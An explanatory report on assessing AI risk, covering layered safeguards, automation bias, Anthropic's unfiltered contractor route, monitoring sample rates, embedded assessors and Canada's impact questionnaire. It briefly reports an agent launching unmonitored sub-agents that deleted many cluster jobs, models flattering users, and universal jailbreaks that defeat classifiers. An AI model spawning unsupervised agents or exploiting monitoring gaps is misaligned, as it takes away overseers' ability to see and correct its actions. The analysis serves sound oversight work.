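Product-safety standards rank protections by how likely they are to keep working. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions for users. A ranking tool with no connection to the payment system can't stop a payment. If the tool is connected, the city could add a lock that requires a second caseworker's approval, but someone could switch it off. A manual telling caseworkers to check before stopping a payment is the weakest option, because busy people skip instructions.

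### How strong the evidence is

Filtering training data resembles safe design. Ziosi and colleagues find emerging evidence that filtering works better on complex science than on simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic meant to exclude certain transcripts of misbehaving AI models from its training data, but Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that the filters were misconfigured for several model generations.

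Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and behave well, often using people's ratings of the models' answers. A model trained to win approval can learn to flatter users at the expense of the truth. Some developers also try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Ziosi and colleagues report that unlearning works in most situations, but that determined users can easily bring the ability back. They also cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. The total leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a failure rate, but it is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

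Most tests of model behaviour use short exchanges, but serious harm can build up over months. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after many separate conversations with ChatGPT, which had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A safeguard that examines one reply at a time can miss a pattern like this.

Filters outside the model can block requests or answers, but monitors only detect problems, so they reduce harm only if someone acts on their alerts in time. OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

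Legal protections, such as a right of appeal, mostly make errors less severe without making them rarer. Documentation can help a deployer choose measures that reduce risk, but it doesn't reduce risk directly.

### From inherent to residual risk

Estimating inherent risk requires testing the system without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes such a test of Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the unprotected model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant still made critical mistakes. The ratio was below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set for stronger protections, but the company applied them anyway because it couldn't rule out that they were needed.

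The next step is to estimate how much harm gets past the safeguards. Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, and each of two filters stops 90% of such requests. The first filter lets 100 through. If the filters fail independently, the second stops 90 of those, and 10 get through. If the second filter misses everything the first one misses, all 100 get through. In general:

requests that get through = *N* × *m* × *c*

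Here *N* is the number of harmful requests, *m* is the share the first filter misses, and *c* is the share of those misses that the second filter also misses. If the second filter stops half of what the first one misses, *c* is 0.5 and 50 requests get through.

To measure *c*, testers have to run the second filter on the requests that got past the first, because *c* can't be calculated from each filter's separate 90% score. They should expect the two filters to miss some of the same requests, especially if one team trained both on the same examples.

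Coverage can matter even more than filter quality. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests reach the model by a route that has no filters. All 50 get through, along with about 10 of the other 950 if the filters are independent, for a total of about 60. Improving both filters to 99% would still leave about 50. Putting the existing filters on the unprotected route would stop far more.

A request that gets past the safeguards doesn't necessarily cause harm. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who needed 20 answers would have to make about 2,000 requests on average, giving monitors many chances to notice. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many questions without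 making the answers much worse.

Mowshowitz objects that an attacker might be stuck at a single step and need only one good answer. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about this and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short exchanges were enough. A reviewer who finds the objection plausible should give less credit to filters that stop most but not all requests.

### Human oversight

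A person who checks an AI system's output is another safeguard, but may make the same mistakes as the system. People tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestion even when they would have judged correctly without it, a habit known as automation bias.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what appeared to be an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong.

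| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists made 80 mistakes per 100 cases. They would have made about 20 if they had ignored the suggestions and been right 80% of the time. Harder images could explain some of the difference, but the effect is too large to dismiss. More experienced radiologists did considerably better, yet even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

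Explaining a model's predictions may not stop people from being misled by them. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding images that showed what the model had relied on recovered only about two points, which could easily have been chance.

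Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in a 2024 review in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate. This is a problem for the oversight of advanced models, because companies increasingly use them for work that the models do better than the people checking it. Ziosi and colleagues note that even experts struggle to find flaws in a complex codebase or errors in an advanced proof.

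These experiments measured accuracy on particular tasks, so they don't show that human oversight is useless. A caseworker may know that a claimant's employer has just closed, which isn't in the data available to the ranking tool. Human review is most likely to work when reviewers are good at the task themselves, have information the system lacks, and have the time and authority to disagree. The city could ask caseworkers to judge some claims before they see the tool's ranking, so that it can't influence their judgment.

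The city can also measure how often its caseworkers catch wrong flags. Suppose a manager plants 50 wrong flags among a month's cases and the caseworkers catch 20. The assessment should then assume that they stop about 40% of wrong flags, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The manager should repeat the test in a busy month, without telling the caseworkers which month it will be.

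### The gap in Anthropic's classifiers

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its more capable models with classifiers that screen prompts and answers and block help with biological and chemical weapons. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic counted these classifiers among its safeguards and rated its models' contribution to the risk from known types of such weapons "very low but not negligible".

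Anthropic had some good evidence that the classifiers worked. It offered outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers took part in an average month. The company had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks that testers found, and knew of no universal jailbreak circulating publicly. The report also listed who could use the models without classifiers: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

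That list left out about 50,000 contractors who had access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers. The classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped the kind of attacker the classifiers guard against.

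Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. According to accounts of that report, the gap lasted so long because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the logging of suspicious traffic as well as the blocking. Traffic that the classifiers would have flagged therefore never reached review (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The accounts don't explain how the company found the gap.

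Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

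This is fairly reassuring about what happened, particularly because most of the conversations were short, but how reassuring depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The exercises included conversations known to involve harmful biology, so Anthropic could estimate this by counting how many of them Sonnet 5 flagged.

The gap still led Anthropic to revise its February assessment. It now rates the risk at that time as low, one step above very low, and admits it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. (Its higher rating for misaligned models had other causes.) The company wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a sensible reason to raise a rating even without evidence of misuse, because the same oversight could have left other routes unprotected.

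The hackers' work showed how well the classifiers resisted attack, but it could not have revealed this gap, because the contractors used a route where the classifiers weren't running. To find the gap, somebody would have had to list every route to the models and send a test request through each one.

A separate incident in April 2026 involved the same platforms. After an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to several models. They could access one of these, Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had already gone unnoticed for weeks.

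Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that reports no failures may not have looked for them, so the lack of reported failures isn't a reason to give it more credit than Anthropic.

### Short track records

Safeguards for new AI systems have short track records because the safeguards, the models and the attackers all keep changing. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers, the evidence in its May 2025 safeguards report came from tests of earlier and pre-release versions. Anthropic has since changed the classifiers repeatedly to make them cheaper and harder to defeat, so much of the older evidence concerns versions that have been replaced.

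A clean record is also weak evidence when the harm is rare. Nine months without a biological attack involving Claude would have been the most likely outcome with or without classifiers. Reviewers can respond with independent testing, monitoring, staged release and a cautious estimate of how well the safeguards work.

Outside testers often find weaknesses that a developer's staff have missed. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

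Reviewers should check exactly what a test of a safeguard covered. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

Monitoring can reveal failures that testing missed, if it covers enough of the system's use. Anthropic's automated monitors examine all internal traffic of some kinds but only 0.2% of other kinds. At the lower rate, an agent would have to misbehave about 350 times before there was an even chance that the sample included at least one instance. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

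A second stage of Anthropic's monitoring removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for people to read. Mowshowitz reports that it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Unlike a second blocking filter, which can only stop more requests, a second alarm stage can only reduce the number of problems people see. For example, if the first stage flags 90% of real problems and the second keeps 45% of those, reviewers see about 40% of the real problems.

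Some AI activity is not monitored. An Anthropic employee gave an open-ended task to an agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that were not monitored. Staff found out when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users or limited abilities and expands access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic first deployed its unreleased Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. It limited Mythos 5 to invited users and gave wider access to Fable 5, whose classifiers block more. A staged release limits the damage from an early mistake. But trusted users seldom try to defeat safeguards, so a first month without incidents among them is weak evidence that the safeguards will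 stop attackers.

Reviewers can also give a safeguard less credit than its test results suggest. Suppose the supplier of the two filters reports that each stops 90% of harmful requests, but has tested them only on old examples and never together. A cautious reviewer might assume that the first stops 80% and that the second stops half of what remains. The estimated number of harmful requests that get through then rises from 10 to 100 in every 1,000. Canada's questionnaire simply caps the reduction in score for safeguards at 15%.

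The size of such a discount is a judgement, so the reviewer should state it and explain it. Without a number or a stated discount, OpenAI's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks from its most capable models leaves a great deal open. A supplier that objects can run the missing test, in this case by trying the second filter on recent requests that got past the first.

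## Who supplies the information and how it is checked

A supplier that runs the missing filter test is still testing its own product and reporting the result. Most of the information in an assessment is self-reported in the same way. For the claim-ranking tool, the supplier provides the facts about training data, accuracy and safeguards, and the city's project team describes the purpose, the setting and the expected savings. Both want the project to go ahead. The claimants know how a late payment affects a household, but they usually aren't given a form to fill in.

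The information imbalance is greater with general-purpose models, because outsiders cannot tell from a finished model how much computing power the developer used, who labelled the data and for what pay, or which internal tests the model failed.

Such a file can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose a supplier makes a change to its tool that has no real effect, then compares the old and new versions on 20 batches of past claims. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The supplier can truthfully report only that one. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every test the supplier ran, preferably written before the results came in.

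### How much developers disclose

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how fully developers report on effects outside the usual capability tests. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public rankings. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from people who had not built the models.

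The researchers scored seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A source got 0 for a subject it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

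Developers averaged 0.77, which is less than a vague mention, and third parties averaged 2.64. Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They scored developers on every subject, including those the developers had ignored, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of a particular subject. A paper found by searching for bias tests is unlikely to score zero on bias. The developers' low average is still informative without the comparison, and companies scored lower than academic developers in the reports they published at release (0.56 against 0.77).

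Environmental reporting declined significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. One conscientious developer can greatly raise the average for a quarter with only four models, but the researchers also found declines when they compared developers with their own earlier releases. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8%) covered data and moderation labour. Third parties rarely covered it either, because they depend on developers to disclose who did the work.

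In ten interviews, people who worked for developers gave several reasons for limited evaluation and reporting. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that the company played down bias because of the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Others lacked staff or good methods, and some computing suppliers won't reveal even the postcode of a data centre, which a developer needs to estimate emissions. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is. But lack of method is a weak excuse for not reporting environmental figures, because developers used to publish them.

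The study scored how thoroughly tests were described, not whether they were sound, so a developer could get full marks for a detailed account of a test that measures the wrong thing. The study also left out joint evaluations with outside bodies on subjects such as biosecurity, so the scores don't reflect how fully developers report on dangerous abilities. Third parties mostly study popular models, so a city whose software runs on an obscure one may find no independent tests of it.

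The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers fewer companies and more subjects, from training data to a model's effects on the economy. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, asked each for a report on its own practices, and scored 13 of them on a 100-point scale. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. AI agents did some of the searching, and people checked what the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more.

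Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how their models are used after release and with what effects. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out that memorised answers inflated the test results.

A change in who supplied the information may explain part of the fall in the average from 58 to 40. In 2024 every company scored had written its own report, and companies that do so score considerably higher. In 2023, when the researchers relied on public information alone, the average was 37. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

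### What each kind of access can verify

Scoring documents shows what a developer chose to publish. To find out whether it is true, outsiders need access to something else.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer reports a result, and how fully | Whether the result is correct |
| The product | How the released version behaves | What the model could do without its safeguards |
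| The model with safeguards removed or its reasoning visible | What it can do, and some of how it does it | How the developer trained it and what internal tests found |
| Private documents and written answers | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence the developer left out or never collected |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the documents match what happened | Anything outside the agreed scope |

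Access to the product alone isn't always enough. Only somebody with internal access could have found the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, for example.

An ordinary deployer seldom has access to anything but the product itself. The city can still count the claim-ranking tool's wrong flags without the model's code by running the tool on 500 old claims that caseworkers have carefully rechecked, as long as the supplier hasn't seen those claims. The city would need the supplier's records to find out why the tool makes those mistakes.

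### METR's review of a "very low" risk

Private documents made a large difference to METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR looked at one section, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy, so it based the argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

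Anthropic gave METR its unpublished survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low.

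Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR considered this a minor problem and saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But because Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, it would have missed any of the other 11 who had misread the question and underrated the model.

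Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but Anthropic still counted a missing answer as a no.

METR also disputed the reasoning. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but progress could become many times faster without it. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research.

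METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model, because the public use came afterwards.

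According to METR, Anthropic responded by preparing corrections. METR expected the company to make clear that one person had not answered and to add the word "modest", which it had left out when describing the software improvements. METR dropped those two objections from an updated version of its review but kept its objections to the answer scale and to the argument about full automation.

Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the arrangement was a pilot, veto publication altogether. It did neither. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, because a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid provoking it. METR had some protection because it could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a failure to publish would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

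### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR saw far more information later in the year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

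With that access, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than it had in the spring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check much less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

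That table is valuable because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust, which is still a lot. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't tell which reading is better. The spring review drew on thinner evidence, but readers can follow almost every step of it.

Heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

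### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. They differ considerably in what they may see and publish.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.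 It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. If that model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the check depends on what the committee does with them.

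Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

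METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a reviewer shouldn't count it as an independent check in the same sense as METR's.

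NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism of the limits on assessors talking to OpenAI staff. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argued that employees are the people who can tell outsiders what those outsiders are missing.

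OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is fair for a first attempt, but the rule on unapproved contacts most discourages the conversations that are most likely to reveal something new. An employee who believes a manager ignored a failed test has little reason to raise it with an assessor who must first tell the company.

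Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The four organisations will see records that no outsider could have requested a year earlier, and their reports should list what they couldn't examine.

### Who chooses the auditor

The accord that six AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 also includes outside checking. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

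The companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

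A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor may then have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to audit against, and the company will have had a large part in writing them. The announced schedule also does not specify who approves the auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside will read its findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter accreditation might bring it business, but the question is a good one. If an audit firm gets 40% of its revenue from one AI developer, a harsh report could lead the developer to replace it with a gentler auditor. Even honest staff might give the client the benefit of the doubt each time the evidence was unclear.

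Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes one source of pressure, but the developer still controls access, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. People also move between assessors and developers. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the transparency index, took a role at Google in October 2025. His colleagues had finalised the scores before then, and they disclosed the move and had his contributions independently reviewed. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A reviewer who receives an audit report should look for information on conflicts and cooling-off periods, who set the audit's scope, and who could have stopped publication.

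### Reasons for keeping information back

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a working attack on a browser before users have installed the fix would help criminals. Benefit files record people's debts and illnesses, and a table of error rates for a group of four claimants could identify one of them. A supplier may also refuse to reveal exactly which facts raise a claim's rank, since people who file false claims could adjust them to avoid detection.

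Redactions of trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic justifies its redactions partly on safety grounds, because methods that speed up other developers could spread dangerous abilities sooner. A company protecting a commercial lead would also say this, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is a reasonable compromise for a security flaw. But if a finding can't help an attacker, such as one about a badly designed survey, there is no need to fix the problem before publication, and a delay without an end date would let OpenAI block publication.

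Much of what a reviewer needs isn't sensitive. A developer can withhold the text of a dangerous answer and still publish how many times testers tried to get one, how often they succeeded and which version they tested. A benefits office can publish figures on wrong flags for each group while protecting its claimants, if the groups are large enough. Readers of Anthropic's Risk Report couldn't see the answer options in its survey, though these would hardly have helped a rival build a better model and were the main reason the survey failed to support its conclusion.

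Where secrecy is justified, an independent assessor can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion, stating what is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. If nobody independent has seen the evidence, a reviewer should give the system no credit for it. This may be unfair to a supplier with excellent private results, but the supplier can fix that by letting an independent assessor examine them. Before the city signs the contract for its claim-ranking tool, it should add a clause that lets a tester it chooses examine the tool and publish the error rates.

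## From answers to a risk rating

After reviewers check the answers, they must combine them into something a manager can act on, such as a score, a coloured square on a chart, a probability, a written argument or a word like "low". The choice of method matters because two methods can give different verdicts on the same facts.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat publishes the scoring rules used to turn answers into a rating in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In the May 2026 version, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (consultation and safeguards), worth up to 77.

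| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The risk points are the raw score, and the rating depends on that score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

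Data can add more points than the system's impact on people. Suppose a system gets the maximum of 82 points for project, decision and impact combined, because it works in a sensitive area and could do lasting damage to people's health, income and rights. If it got no points in the other three areas, its score would be 49%, and the government would rate its impact as "moderate". Few real systems would score zero on data, but adding up points still means that harmless answers in one area can offset alarming ones in another.

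Good safeguards can lower the score, but only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 61.6 of 77:

score = raw score, with 61 mitigation points or fewer

score = 0.85 × raw score, with 62 or more

A project with a raw score of 90 is at 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II, but with 61 points it stays at Level III. A single point can decide the level, and in an older version of the form a department could earn one by keeping a log of the times staff overrode the software.

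Under this all-or-nothing rule, a department with 61 or fewer mitigation points gets no deduction, and any department with between 62 and the maximum of 77 gets the same one. The deduction applies to the whole raw score, whichever risks the safeguards address, so excellent privacy protection can offset points a system received for decisions that are hard to reverse. The deduction moves a project from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is between 87 and about 100. A project with 110 points stays in Level III because the deduction lowers its score only to 55%.

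### What the level changes

The level determines what the department must do before and after launch. The table lists two of these duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | None |
| II | Documentation on how the system works | None |
| III | Documentation and training courses | The department's most senior official |
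| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the 90-point example, the one extra mitigation point would remove the need for both the training courses and the senior official's approval.

Other duties grow with the level. Projects at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Software may make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At Level I, the department need only publish a general explanation of common results, while at Levels III and IV, people who are refused a benefit must get an explanation of their own case.

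The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Some current duties may therefore be stricter than those in the table.

Carrying out these duties doesn't lower a project's level. A department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. This makes sense, because otherwise completing a peer review could lower a project to a level that doesn't require one.

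### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that isn't sure whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. It has the opposite effect for the risk questions, because a department that has never checked whether its system creates barriers for disabled people gets the same points as one that checked and found none.

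Suppose a department's known answers add up to 80 points, or 47%, and it can't answer four risk questions worth zero to three points each. Following the instruction, it reports 80 points and a Level II project. If all four answers were the worst possible, the score would be 92, or 54%, and the project would be Level III.

The timing makes this worse because departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least about the system, and use the result to plan safeguards and consultations. They complete it again before launch and can then correct a rating that was too low. But by then the team has designed the system around the lighter duties that came with that rating, and a higher one could mean an expensive delay.

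If the highest-scoring option were used for each unanswered question instead, a new project with 30 of them might land in Level IV before anyone had decided which data to use, and teams would soon learn to guess rather than admit they didn't know. Reporting both totals would be better. A result of "80 to 92 points, Level II or III" shows the uncertainty and gives the department a good reason to answer those four questions first.

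### A completed assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire for its Machine Learning Workload project, which concerns unemployment benefits. Since 2013, new information about claims has led to about 300,000 recalculations a year. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation in a backlog of older claims would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the recalculations predicted to change nothing and send the others to officers.

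The project received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the risk points. The department chose "little to no impact" for the project's effects on rights, on equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment, and each answer added one point.

An earlier version of the tool had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. If those maximums applied here, the project scored 24%, two or three risk points short of Level II, and its 63% on mitigation was too low for the deduction. A few debatable answers could then have decided the level. For example, the department answered "no" when asked whether clients in this line of business were particularly vulnerable, although all of them had lost work or income.

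A reviewer who read only the total would also have missed that some answers conflict and some repeat the same text. In the risk section, the department wrote that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points, but in the mitigation section it claimed a point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other system. It also pasted the same two sentences about reducing the backlog into six answers, including those meant to explain why the effects on rights and equality would be small.

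The most informative answer earned just one point. The department reported that the model was 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change, and that the worst case was the model classing a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more money. Suppose this means that one in ten of the claims it closes should have changed. Then 10,000 of every 100,000 closures would be wrong, and some would leave people underpaid. None of the scored questions in that version covered the number of people affected.

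A low rating may still have been right. Officers check a random sample of the claims the model predicts will stay the same, and they recalculate any claim a client asks about. But people who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask, and a Level I rating doesn't require the department to notify them that it uses the system.

A score of 30 on this form is also not comparable with a 30 today, which is 18% of the current maximum. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canadian officials have repeatedly changed the questionnaire's criteria and scoring and consider it a work in progress. The 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. Anyone comparing two published assessments therefore needs to check their version numbers first.

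### Likelihood and severity matrices

Many organisations use a simpler method. Reviewers give each risk a rank from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for severity, then find the square where the two meet on a grid. The squares run from green for rare and minor harms to red for frequent and grave ones. Some organisations also multiply the two ranks to get a score from 1 to 25.

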